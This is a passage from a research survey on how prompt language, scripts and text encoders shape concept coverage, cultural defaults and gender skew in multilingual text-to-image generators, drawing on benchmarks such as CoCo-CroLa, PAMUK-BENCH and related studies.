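$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}a_i\cdot o_j,\qquad \text{correctness}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}a_i\cdot b_j .$$

Saxon and Wang's "inverse distinctiveness" measures how much a generator's pictures for one noun resemble its pictures for other nouns in the same language.

The noun "dog" shows why one score isn't enough. DALL-E Mini, an open model trained on English captions, drew dogs when the prompt was in Spanish or Indonesian but people when it was in Japanese. DALL-E Mega, its larger version, drew outdoor scenes that looked vaguely like Israel when given the Hebrew word. The scores in this table are invented to show the pattern that such pictures would produce.

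| Prompt language | Pictures for "dog" | Self-consistency | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Dogs | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Japanese | People | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Hebrew | Outdoor scenes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The Japanese pictures resemble each other and differ from those for other nouns, so only the correctness score reveals the mistake. In Hebrew, pictures for different nouns also overlap heavily, with "airplane" and "face" both producing the same kind of scenery. Self-consistency falls when a generator's pictures for the same noun vary widely. Even in English, DALL-E 2 produced portraits, toys and dogs for "prince".

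Saxon and Wang also tried longer prompts in Spanish and Japanese, such as "a dog made of fire standing on the moon". If a generator had failed to depict a noun when prompted with it alone, it also failed to depict it in these scenes. This was a small check because they used only two such prompts.

### Results for generators from 2021 and 2022

The table gives average correctness, multiplied by 100, for six of the nine generators that Saxon and Wang tested. The reference pictures come from English prompts, except those for CogView 2, a Chinese-trained model, which come from Chinese prompts.

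| Generator | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mega | 81 | 65 | 64 | 51 | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 26 | 34 | 24 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 37 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 36 |
| AltDiffusion-m9 | 64 | 59 | 49 | 43 | 55 | 55 | 38 |
| CogView 2 | 37 | 42 | 39 | 42 | 62 | 40 | 38 |

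The models trained mainly on English did best in English, worse in other languages with the Latin alphabet, and generally worst in other scripts. The nouns a model could depict when prompted in Spanish tended to be the same ones it could depict in German and Indonesian, but there was much less overlap between Spanish and Japanese. AltDiffusion, whose encoder was trained on Chinese and Japanese, did far better than Stable Diffusion 2 in both languages.

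The scores came from an English-trained CLIP, which might have favoured English. The results for CogView 2, which was trained on Chinese, make this less likely to explain the whole pattern. Saxon and Wang also scored pictures by their similarity to the English noun itself, and CogView 2 got 25 for Chinese prompts and 20 or 21 for every other language, including English.

Comparisons between generators are less reliable. The English score measures how similar a generator's English pictures are to one another, so a generator that draws very similar dogs scores higher than one that draws varied dogs. That probably explains why DALL-E 2 scored 61 in English and DALL-E Mega 81, although their pictures were almost equally similar to the English noun (27 and 28). Comparing each generator's scores in other languages with its own English score makes more sense. DALL-E 2's score fell 17 points from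 English to Chinese, and DALL-E Mega's fell 52.

### What an English CLIP encoder receives

Part of the difficulty arises in tokenization, before the encoder processes the text. CLIP's tokenizer represents text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and joins byte sequences that were common in its training text into tokens. English letters take one byte each, and a common word such as "eye" becomes a single token. The Hebrew word for eye, עין, takes six bytes, two for each letter, and can become as many as six tokens, depending on which sequences the tokenizer learned to join.

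The encoding of every Hebrew letter begins with the byte D7, which appears in no other script. An encoder trained on few Hebrew captions could learn what kind of picture usually accompanies D7 without learning any Hebrew words. This may be why DALL-E 2 drew desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for "eye". Saxon and Wang attribute the scenery to a small, unrepresentative sample in the training data, but they did not test the tokenizer.

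Hindi suffers more, because a Hindi letter or vowel sign takes three bytes and the tokenizer cuts words at vowel signs before it joins anything. A test sentence from Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PAMUK-BENCH*, shows the effect. The English version is "A person wearing blue jeans is riding a skateboard", and the Hindi version contains the word स्केटबोर्ड, which is just "skateboard" in Hindi script. The tokenizer splits it into at least nine pieces:

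स · ् · क · े · टब · ो · र · ् · ड

Five of these are consonants or pairs of consonants, and the other four are vowel signs and marks that join consonants. The whole sentence has nine words and 120 bytes, so it becomes between 31 and 120 tokens, while the English sentence needs about ten. CLIP accepts 77 tokens, including two that mark the start and end, and the software usually discards any beyond that, so an ordinary Hindi sentence may lose its last words.

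The pieces still spell the word exactly, and an encoder trained on enough Hindi captions could learn to interpret them, but English CLIP was trained on few. Gheorghe and colleagues measured the effect without using a generator. They gave CLIP translated captions and had it rank the photographs in MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first relevant photograph, so a score of 1 means a relevant photograph always came first.

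| Caption language | English CLIP | CLIP with a multilingual text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.471 | 0.552 |
| French | 0.162 | 0.400 |
| Italian | 0.106 | 0.457 |
| Danish | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| Romanian | 0.044 | 0.409 |
| Arabic | 0.004 | 0.342 |
| Hindi | 0.001 | 0.307 |

A shared alphabet is of limited help. The scores show that English CLIP could use very little of the Danish and Romanian captions, though it had seen nearly all of their letters. The multilingual version also did better in English, so language isn't the only difference between the two models, but its advantage there is tiny compared with the gap in Hindi.

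### A large gap in Arabic and Hindi

*PAMUK-BENCH* also tests generators. It contains 10,200 English prompts, nearly all captions from MS COCO, with translations into six languages. People wrote or corrected 81% of the translations. The researchers accepted the rest because at least three of six machine translations were identical. They generated one picture for each test prompt and computed its CLIP score against the English caption, multiplied by 100.

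| Generator | Text encoder | English | French | Italian | Danish | Romanian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 27.1 | 22.3 | 20.3 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Two CLIPs and T5 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| PixArt-Sigma | T5 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Scale-RAE | Qwen, a multilingual language model | 26.6 | 23.5 | 21.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 12.3 | 11.4 |

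Every generator did best in English. PixArt-Sigma uses T5 instead of CLIP to read prompts, yet it failed in Arabic and Hindi about as badly as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so poor coverage isn't unique to CLIP. T5 had also learned mainly from English text. Scale-RAE, which uses a multilingual language model as its encoder, outperformed the other generators in Arabic and Hindi but trailed Stable Diffusion 3.5 in all four European languages, so a multilingual encoder evidently doesn't guarantee good coverage.

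For PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researchers converted Arabic and Hindi prompts into Latin letters, so these two models never received the original scripts. Their low scores show how poorly they handled an unusual spelling of each language, and the table can't isolate the effect of script.

Gheorghe and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training a version of each generator for each language, using roughly 8,000 translated captions. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-Sigma, they adjusted only the text encoders, until the generator gave nearly the same output for a translated prompt as for the English original. For Scale-RAE, they adjusted the language model that encodes the prompt.

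| Generator | Arabic, before | Arabic, after | Hindi, before | Hindi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6.4 | 16.0 | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.8 | 17.4 | 7.4 | 18.6 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 4.9 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 23.2 |
| Scale-RAE | 12.3 | 25.2 | 11.4 | 25.0 |

These results are strong evidence that the encoder causes much of the loss of concept coverage. PixArt-Sigma's picture-drawing network did not change, so it must already have been able to draw most of the scenes in the Hindi prompts but lacked an encoder that could encode those prompts accurately. Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved less, even though the researchers also adjusted part of its picture-drawing network. One reason may be that its tokenizer breaks Hindi into fragments, but it is also the oldest and simplest of the four models.

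The training target was always the output for the English prompt, so this training would also carry any Western default over to the new language, as the theory predicts. *PAMUK-BENCH* did not measure this, and captions about skateboards and trains aren't well suited to measuring it.

In preliminary tests for *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), the recent open-weight models, including FLUX.2-dev, also followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably than English and Chinese ones. The researchers therefore ran their main tests of these models only in English and Chinese.

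### A small gap in Chinese

The best commercial systems now seem to handle Chinese almost as well as English. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 generators in both languages on 1,000 prompts, half of them short and half long and detailed. GPT Image 2 came first overall, with 64.7 in Chinese and 65.2 in English, and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro came fifth in both languages.

A vision-language model gave the scores, applying 56 criteria it had learned from the ratings of 80 annotators from art academies. Its ranking of the generators agreed closely with human experts' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92). However, the criteria include lighting, composition and originality as well as whether the picture matches the prompt. A generator could fail on a few concepts in Chinese and make up for it with attractive pictures, so a gap of half a point in the total doesn't prove equal coverage.

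It also does not prove that the encoder processes both languages equally well, since a commercial system may rewrite or translate the prompt first. Chinese is one of the most favourable cases, because several companies in the test develop their models for Chinese users. One of them is Alibaba, whose researchers built the benchmark.

*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (August 2026) introduced LingT2I, a broader benchmark with 33,000 prompts in ten widely used languages. LingT2I scores the requested content separately from any text inside the picture. A generator might draw an Arabic shop sign when asked but misspell the text on it. The paper found that performance was still unequal between languages and that there were trade-offs between the different measures, so a single score per language could be misleading. The pictures also varied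 with the language of the prompt and the culture associated with it.

### A wrong picture or a different house

An image generated from a prompt in another language can differ from the English one and still be correct. If a generator given the Japanese word for "house" draws a mountain landscape, it has failed on concept coverage. A house with a tiled roof and sliding doors would be correct, and so would one with a front lawn and a double garage. CoCo-CroLa's correctness score would probably be highest for the one with the garage, if that is what the generator draws in English.

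Saxon and Wang expect people in different language communities to picture different things for words such as "face" and "person", and they acknowledge that this puts an unavoidable upper limit on scores in any test across cultures. Comparing the picture with the English word instead of the English pictures doesn't fully solve the problem, because CLIP probably matches some kinds of house to the word "house" better than others, as its low scores for photographs from poorer homes suggest.

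The other two scores can help, but they don't distinguish a generator that draws Japanese houses from one that draws people for "dog". Both should have high self-consistency and low overlap, since each generator's pictures for the word resemble each other and don't resemble its pictures for other concepts. A person therefore still needs to look at the pictures when correctness is low and the other two scores are normal. A Japanese speaker could judge whether each picture shows a house and, separately, what kind of house it shows.

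Cultural differences can't account for the largest gaps. Scores for Arabic and Hindi prompts were often less than a third of the English ones, and a Hindi prompt about a person in blue jeans on a skateboard leaves little room for local variation. Differences of a few points, like those between English and French in *PAMUK-BENCH*, are harder to interpret.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, use nearly the opposite standard. They think a prompt's language carries cultural meaning that the picture should preserve, so they would count an American-looking house for a Japanese prompt as a failure. They found that current multilingual generators often produce culturally neutral or English-leaning pictures. Their analysis of two models suggests that the cultural knowledge is present but the prompt doesn't activate it strongly enough. Holtermann and colleagues, however, found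 that pictures were often stereotyped when they followed a prompt's language more than its meaning.

A developer who chose a multilingual model by its correctness score could therefore end up with more of the pictures that Shi and colleagues object to. The score would rise sharply if the Japanese prompt produced American houses instead of landscapes, and it would fall again if the generator then learned to draw Japanese houses.

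## Experiments on prompt language as a cultural cue

If a generator draws a tiled roof for a Japanese prompt about a house, the roof may result from the meaning of the word for "house" or only from the Japanese writing. To separate these influences, Holtermann and colleagues asked for a person of one culture in the language of another and checked which culture the picture matched.

The English prompts combined 171 cultural identities, such as German, Sudanese and Japanese, with three phrasings and the words "person", "woman" and "man". This gave 1,539 prompts, such as "A photo of a German person". Native speakers checked and corrected translations into Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Seven generators then each produced one image per prompt in each language, about 151,000 in all. The generators were AltDiffusion,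 Kandinsky 2.1 and 3, Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3, and FLUX.1-dev.

### A German person, requested in Korean

The researchers call their measure the Surface-over-Semantics (SoS) score. "Surface" is the prompt's language and "semantics" is the culture it names. Let $e_o$ be the CLIP vector of picture o. Let $\mathrm{sem}_c$ be the average vector of all pictures whose prompts named culture c, in any language, and $\mathrm{sur}_l$ the average for all prompts in language l, whatever culture they named. A picture drawn for culture c from a prompt in language l then scores

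$$\mathrm{SoS}_{c,l}(o)=\cos(\mathrm{sem}_c,e_o)-\cos(\mathrm{sur}_l,e_o).$$

Despite the name, the score is positive when the picture follows the meaning and negative when it follows the language.

When the prompt asks for "a German person" in Korean, for example, the German average covers 882 pictures (nine prompts in each of 14 languages from seven generators), and the Korean average covers 10,773 (nine prompts for each of 171 identities from seven generators). The similarities in this table are invented.

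| Picture | Similarity to German average | Similarity to Korean average | SoS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man outside a half-timbered house | 0.74 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| Woman in a hanbok | 0.60 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Butterflies in a dreamlike landscape | 0.41 | 0.46 | −0.05 |

The last row shows a weakness in the score. Kandinsky 3 often drew dreamlike scenes with butterflies from Korean prompts, and those pictures are part of the Korean average, so a new picture of butterflies counts as following the language even though nothing in it is Korean. A negative score can mean either that the generator associates Korean writing with Korea or just that it couldn't interpret the prompt.

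To check the score, three people with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds chose the best-fitting culture for each of 450 pictures from five options, which included the culture in the prompt and one that matched the prompt's language. The score agreed with the majority choice for 74% of the pictures, but for only 51% of those from English prompts. Holtermann and colleagues think English prompts gave such varied pictures that their average is a poor reference. They also repeated the analysis with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and found the same patterns, so the results don't depend on CLIP.

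### Which languages overrode the prompt

AltDiffusion was the only generator with a positive mean score, 0.05. Kandinsky 3 was almost neutral at −0.007, while Kandinsky 2.1 averaged −0.043 and Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest mean, −0.048. These means are small on a scale from −1 to 1, probably because nearly all the prompts asked for a picture of a person, which would make the two averages in each comparison very similar.

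The researchers called a language's pull "strong" for a generator if its median score was in the lowest quarter of all generator-language pairs. Every generator except AltDiffusion had two to six such languages. This definition is relative, so about a quarter of the pairs would count as strong even if the effect were small everywhere.

FLUX.1-dev followed the language most in Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese. AltDiffusion mostly followed the meaning, but it followed the language in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers did not train it on. Its multilingual encoder is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference, though Kandinsky 2.1 has one too.

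Holtermann and colleagues pooled the averages across generators so that no single model's quirks would define a culture or a language. Pooling could have inflated AltDiffusion's score, because six sevenths of the Korean average comes from other generators and AltDiffusion's Korean-prompted pictures may simply have looked unlike theirs. However, a plot of the picture vectors suggests that the difference in scores is real. AltDiffusion's pictures formed only small clusters by language, for Amharic and Finnish among others. Stable Diffusion 3's pictures formed clearly separate groups for Arabic, Amharic, Hindi and Turkish prompts, and one shared group for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

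The researchers repeated the test in seven languages with prompts such as "A photo of a house a German person lives in". The scores for houses and people correlated at 0.876, so the languages that overrode the named culture for people tended to do so for houses too.

All these prompts name a culture, including the ones about houses, so the scores don't measure what a generator draws for just "a person" or "a house", in English or any other language.

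### What the pictures contained

To find out what each prompt language added to the pictures, Holtermann and colleagues had a vision-language model describe every picture, then looked for words that were unusually common with a particular language and generator. This is how they found the snowy forests that Stable Diffusion drew from Finnish prompts. More than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had descriptions with words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". AltDiffusion had a positive average, but "saree" still appeared in over 16% of the descriptions of its pictures from Hindi prompts, which could have named any of the 171 identities.

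Other results had little to do with the countries where the prompt languages are spoken. The word "blood" appeared in almost a quarter of descriptions of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Chinese prompts, and pictures from Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts also showed people with scars and blood. Kandinsky 3 produced butterflies and fantasy scenes for prompts in six languages, including Hindi and Amharic. These pictures look more like the result of unfamiliar text than of knowledge about a culture.

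The researchers also compared the words with a published list of visual stereotypes. FLUX.1-dev's pictures from Chinese prompts matched 61.9% of the Chinese entries, but the list includes general words such as "red", "bright" and "short". The only Finnish entry is "sauna", which no Finnish prompt to FLUX.1-dev produced. The comparison would not count the snowy forests, although they are clear evidence of a language cue.

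### The effect inside the encoder

A text encoder processes a prompt in a stack of layers, and the generator normally receives vectors from near the end of the stack. Holtermann and colleagues instead generated images using the vectors from every fourth layer. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses OpenCLIP, and Kandinsky 3, which uses the language model Flan-UL2. They prompted both in the 13 languages other than English and computed new averages for each layer.

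Scores were only slightly negative in early layers, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and became more negative in later layers. From layer 20 of Kandinsky 3's encoder, scores for European languages moved back towards zero, while those for most Asian languages fell further.

Holtermann and colleagues suggest that encoders work out meaning mostly in their later layers and fall back on surface cues in languages they have seen too little of. Part of the growth could also come simply from the pictures becoming recognisable. The generator never learned to use early-layer vectors and often produces little more than noise from them. Noise resembles both averages about equally, which would keep scores near zero. This effect is less likely to explain why European and Asian languages diverged in Kandinsky 3. That model's encoder is not CLIP, so the language cue can't be due to CLIP alone.

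In an open generator, the encoder must at least pass on the language cue, but the training images determine whether that cue produces a forest or a desert. Commercial systems may also add a cue before the prompt reaches the encoder, since *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* traced some stereotyping to a hidden prompt-rewriting step in an audit of 15 languages.

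### Translating a single word

Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, tested 200 concepts, such as "food", "wedding" and "god", in ten languages and on six generators, though not every generator covered every language. Some prompts did not name a culture. Each prompt had up to five versions, and the generator produced four images for each.

| Version | Example for food and Russian |
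|---|---|
| English | a photo of food |
| Fully translated | фотография еды |
| Only the concept translated | a photo of еда |
| Nation named in English | a photo of Russian food |
| English plus random letters | a photo of food, followed by meaningless Cyrillic letters |

For one measure, Ventura and colleagues compared each picture with phrases such as "a photo with Spanish style" in OpenCLIP's vector space, then averaged the results for each language. When only the concept was translated, Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures matched the expected nationality more reliably than AltDiffusion's. The researchers conclude that naming the nation in English can make up for this difference.

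AltDiffusion's errors all went toward American or German style when the concepts were translated, but were more evenly spread when the prompt named the nation. This fits the earlier prediction that an encoder that understands foreign words better can make the images more Western. Stable Diffusion's encoder understands other languages less well but keeps more information about which language the user wrote in.

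Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses an OpenCLIP encoder, so OpenCLIP isn't an independent test of its pictures. Ventura and colleagues also used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to guess each picture's country of origin. The table gives the share of picture sets for which most of the guesses were correct. Each figure is an average over several kinds of prompt, apparently including those that named the country. The last column is for a hybrid that uses the language model Llama 2 to encode prompts for the image-generating network of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

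| Language | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AltDiffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Llama 2 hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Hindi | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Greek | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Hebrew | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
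| German | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| English | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

AltDiffusion's high Hindi score agrees with Holtermann and colleagues' finding that Hindi was one of the prompt languages that influenced the model's images. Like Hindi, Greek and Hebrew were not among its supported languages, but its scores for them are close to zero, so an unsupported language evidently doesn't always produce a recognisable national setting.

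The last two columns come close to testing the encoder alone. With Llama 2 in place of CLIP, the score rose for Russian but fell sharply for Greek, Hebrew and French, so changing the encoder can greatly change how much national character appears in the picture. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because joining the two networks must have required some further training, and the averages don't separate the effect of language from the effect of naming a nation.

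English had the lowest average score of the ten languages, even though BLIP-2, which judged the pictures, only had to recognise them as American. Ventura and colleagues suspect that English captions cover so much of the world that English carries little cultural information. Another possible explanation is that BLIP-2 handles American scenes as a default and doesn't associate them with a particular origin. On a smaller set of pictures, BLIP-2 identified the intended origin only 45% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4.

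The pictures also differed in how modern they looked. BLIP-2 classified each one by whether it had more modern or more ancient features, and the score was the share of modern pictures minus the share of ancient ones. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score was 0.26 for English prompts, −0.51 for Arabic and −0.52 for Hindi. *Exposing Blindspots* found a similar contrast when English prompts named different countries, so a generator may give a culture an old-fashioned look whether the prompt names the culture or is written in its language.

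Even meaningless text could act as a cultural cue. Ventura and colleagues used an algorithm to find strings of up to ten letters that moved an English prompt's vector towards a national style, and tested them on six concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The expected nationality ranked first for all six concepts in Chinese and Hindi, five in Arabic, four in Hebrew and three in Russian. The search and the scoring both used OpenCLIP, which probably inflates these results. The results are still consistent with the experiments in which a single foreign character changed the people in a picture.

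### Plain prompts in 15 languages

Shi and colleagues come closer to measuring what a plain prompt produces in other languages. They collected culturally typical photographs for 15 languages and wrote two captions for each in the local language, one that named the culture and one that described only the object, such as "Silver milk jug". Two vision-language models then matched each generated picture to one of 15 language regions or called it unrecognisable.

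With the plain captions, the judges identified the region of 9.4% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures, 14.8% of FLUX.1-dev's, 23.1% of AltDiffusion's and 25.1% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. Guessing among the 15 regions would be right 6.7% of the time. Naming the culture raised AltDiffusion's score to 44.4%.

These low scores are compatible with Ventura and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion's pictures usually matched the expected nationality, because the two studies measured different things. Ventura and colleagues averaged over many concepts before choosing the top nationality, so a slight but consistent lean towards the expected one was enough. Shi and colleagues judged each picture separately, and a faint lean would rarely make a single picture recognisable. Many metal boxes and milk jugs also show no sign of nationality, even in a photograph. Together, the evidence suggests that language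 shifts the average noticeably but leaves most plain pictures without a clear local setting.

The low scores don't all have the same cause. Shi and colleagues found that AltDiffusion usually drew the right object without regional style, so its pictures mostly lack cultural detail. Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest score on a separate measure of how well pictures satisfied the prompt, so its pictures may lack the object itself.

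### Language and gender

The effect of language extends beyond nationality. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, used 3,630 prompts in nine languages to ask five multilingual generators for people with 150 occupations and 20 character traits. Each generator drew 100 faces per prompt, and a classifier labelled their apparent gender. If P(x) is the share of women for prompt x, the skew over a set of prompts X is

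$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left|P(x)-0.5\right|.$$

The measure ranges from 0 for an even gender split to 0.5 when every prompt produces faces of only one gender. Each share is calculated from 100 faces, so choosing each face's gender by coin flip would still give about 0.04.

All five generators were clearly skewed, and the size of the skew depended on the prompt language. Switching from French to Spanish substantially increased MultiFusion's skew. In one example with the same starting noise, the English "doctor" and the German "Doktor" gave nearly identical portraits that differed in gender.

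That pair isn't a perfect translation, because "Doktor" can mean a doctor of either gender or specifically a man. But grammar doesn't explain the whole pattern. Friedrich and colleagues found no clear link between the skew and how much a language marks gender. The skew varied even among English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, whose occupation nouns are gender-neutral. Describing the job without using its title lowered the skew on average but never removed it. Explicitly feminine job titles produced images of almost only women, so the generators could draw women in these jobs when asked.

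In languages a generator had not learned, the skew fell almost to chance level. This was not an improvement, because the pictures were nearly random and poorly matched the prompts. A similar problem could affect audits of the Western default. If a generator can't interpret the Amharic word for "wedding" and draws a desert, its pictures will look less Western but won't show a wedding.

### The same picture or a local one

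Researchers disagree about whether a prompt's language should affect the picture at all. *NeoBabel* (2025) proposes a consistency score based on the principle that prompts with the same meaning should give visually similar pictures in every language. This is appealing for a doctor's gender, because a hospital making a leaflet in German and English would not expect the translation to change the gender of the doctor shown.

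However, a consistency score does not establish which picture all the languages should share, so a generator that drew a white wedding for every language would score well. For prompts that mix languages, *NeoBabel* uses the picture from the original English prompt as the reference, so any Western default in that picture would also become part of the target.

Shi and colleagues want the picture to reflect the culture of the prompt's language, and they point out that chatbots often adapt their answers in this way. They require the local details to suit the context and match real-world frequencies, and they had experts remove stereotypes from their reference pictures. By this standard, a prompt for a house written in Japanese should usually produce a Japanese house, but not a stereotype such as a temple with a samurai outside.

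Deciding which culture a language stands for is difficult. Shi and colleagues use French to represent parts of Africa, whereas Ventura and colleagues treat France as the expected origin for French. An image of a street in Dakar could therefore count as correct in one study and wrong in the other. A user may also write in French because it is the language of their school or office, with no particular place in mind.

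When a prompt names a culture, as a request in Korean for a German person does, the prompt's language should not override that culture. "House of the president" doesn't specify a country, so writing it in Korean makes it more likely that a Korean president is meant. Holtermann and colleagues recommend that generators vary how strongly they follow the prompt's language depending on the kind of prompt.

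"A wedding" is a harder case, because the word means much the same in every language but the clothes and buildings differ between cultures. The prompt's language gives some evidence of what the user has in mind, which would justify changing the mix of pictures without giving every user the same local ceremony. There is no agreed standard for that mix. Friedrich and colleagues chose an even split for gender while acknowledging that no single reference is correct. An even split between cultures would first require deciding which cultures to count.

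A rule that infers culture from the prompt's language would help least with English. Ventura and colleagues treat America as the expected origin for English prompts, so an American wedding counts as a success on their measure. A user in Lagos who types "a wedding" in English would still get an American picture.

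## Experiments that change one component at a time

Comparisons between finished generators leave the cause of a default uncertain, because the models usually differ in both their training pictures and their text encoders. Some researchers have instead retrained one component and left the rest unchanged. Their experiments on the encoder give strong evidence about how the prompt's language affects the image, but much less about what happens when the prompt is in plain English.

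### A single foreign letter

Besides the actress portraits described earlier, Struppek and colleagues tested homoglyphs in DALL-E 2 with the prompt "A city in bright sunshine". They replaced its first letter with a Greek capital alpha, which looks the same. The pictures showed Greek architecture, and two of the four resembled Athens. With the Scandinavian letter Å instead, DALL-E 2 drew waterside cities that could have been Trondheim or Bergen.

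To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other subjects, such as food and religion. They generated ten pictures per prompt with and without a foreign letter, using the same starting noise. Let $x_i$ be a picture from the ordinary prompt, $\tilde x_i$ its counterpart with the letter, and $z_i$ a version of the prompt that names the expected culture, such as "A small Greek town". With S for cosine similarity in OpenCLIP's vector space,

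$$\text{relative bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde x_i,z_i)-S(x_i,z_i)}{S(x_i,z_i)}.$$

A value of 50% means that the letter made the pictures 50% more similar to the description naming the culture. The Greek letter mainly affected pictures of buildings, while a Korean and an African letter strongly affected pictures of people. An Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts, and a Cyrillic one had a weaker effect. In longer prompts, the influence of a single letter could disappear.

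The letter's influence must reach the generator through the encoder, but that doesn't show that CLIP itself links Korean letters with Korea. The letter might only make CLIP's output unusual in a particular way, and the generator might have learned from its training pictures what usually goes with that pattern.

Struppek and colleagues therefore examined CLIP's text vectors directly and found that letters from the same script clustered together. They then took the difference between the vectors for a Korean letter and a Latin one and added it to the vectors of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures changed in much the same way as when the prompt contained the Korean letter. This suggests that the cue behaves like a direction in CLIP's vector space that also works on other prompts, although the direction's meaning could still come from the generator.

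A further test needs no generator. The Word Embedding Association Test compares two sets of words, X and Y, with two sets of letters, A and B. Here X contains words associated with the West and Y words associated with another culture, while A contains Latin letters and B the letters of that culture's script. Each word w receives a score, and the effect size d compares the scores of the two sets:

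$$s(w)=\mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),$$

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\mathrm{stdev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}.$$

When the two word sets are the same size, d cannot exceed 2.

| Script | CLIP, effect size | CLIP, p-value | Multilingual CLIP, effect size | Multilingual CLIP, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
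| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.0210 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

CLIP's text encoder thus associates scripts with cultures even without an image generator. The African result is probably weaker because some of the letters also occur in other languages.

Multilingual CLIP, trained on about a hundred languages, showed no significant association, but the effect size of 0.40 and p-value of 0.24 suggest that the test could easily miss a modest one. Struppek and colleagues also didn't connect this encoder to a generator. AltDiffusion, which uses a different multilingual encoder, still drew many sarees from Hindi prompts, so a result for single letters may not hold for whole sentences.

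The same cue can also have different effects in different generators. The letter ọ, which is used in Vietnamese and in an alphabet for African languages, made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African. Both systems use CLIP, though not necessarily the same version, so either the encoders or the training pictures could explain the difference.

### Retraining the encoder to ignore the letter

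Struppek and colleagues then retrained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing its image-generating network. With E for the original encoder and E′ for the retrained one, they minimised

$$L=-\,\mathrm{mean}_{z}\,S\big(E(z),E'(z)\big)-\sum_{h}\mathrm{mean}_{z'}\,S\big(E(z'),E'(z'\oplus h)\big),$$

where z and z′ are English captions and z′ ⊕ h is a caption with one Latin letter replaced by the foreign letter h. The first term keeps the vectors for ordinary captions where they were. The second moves a caption containing a foreign letter to the position of its all-Latin original. Training took only 500 steps and covered five foreign letters.

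Relative bias fell almost to zero, though small effects remained in a few cases, such as the African letter. The FID on everyday photographs rose from 17.05 to 17.22, so the retraining barely affected image quality.

Together with the association test, this is strong evidence that the encoder causes the language cue, at least for single letters. It does not show what causes the Western default. The first term of the loss preserves the vectors for plain English prompts, so Stable Diffusion should draw the same weddings from "a wedding" as before. The second term returns prompts with a Korean letter to that default.

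Struppek and colleagues recognise that removing the cue has a drawback. They describe these generators as favouring Western culture, especially that of the United States, and suggest that users could insert letters from their own script to get pictures closer to their own culture. With the retrained encoder, that would no longer work for the five letters.

### Moving the vectors for occupations

*LightFair* changes what Stable Diffusion draws from plain English prompts by fine-tuning the text encoder with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the original weights. It tests gender, race, age, and gender combined with race, but not nationality or culture. Of the tested attributes, race is the most closely related to the Western default, but the test uses only three groups (white, black and Asian) and portraits of people at work.

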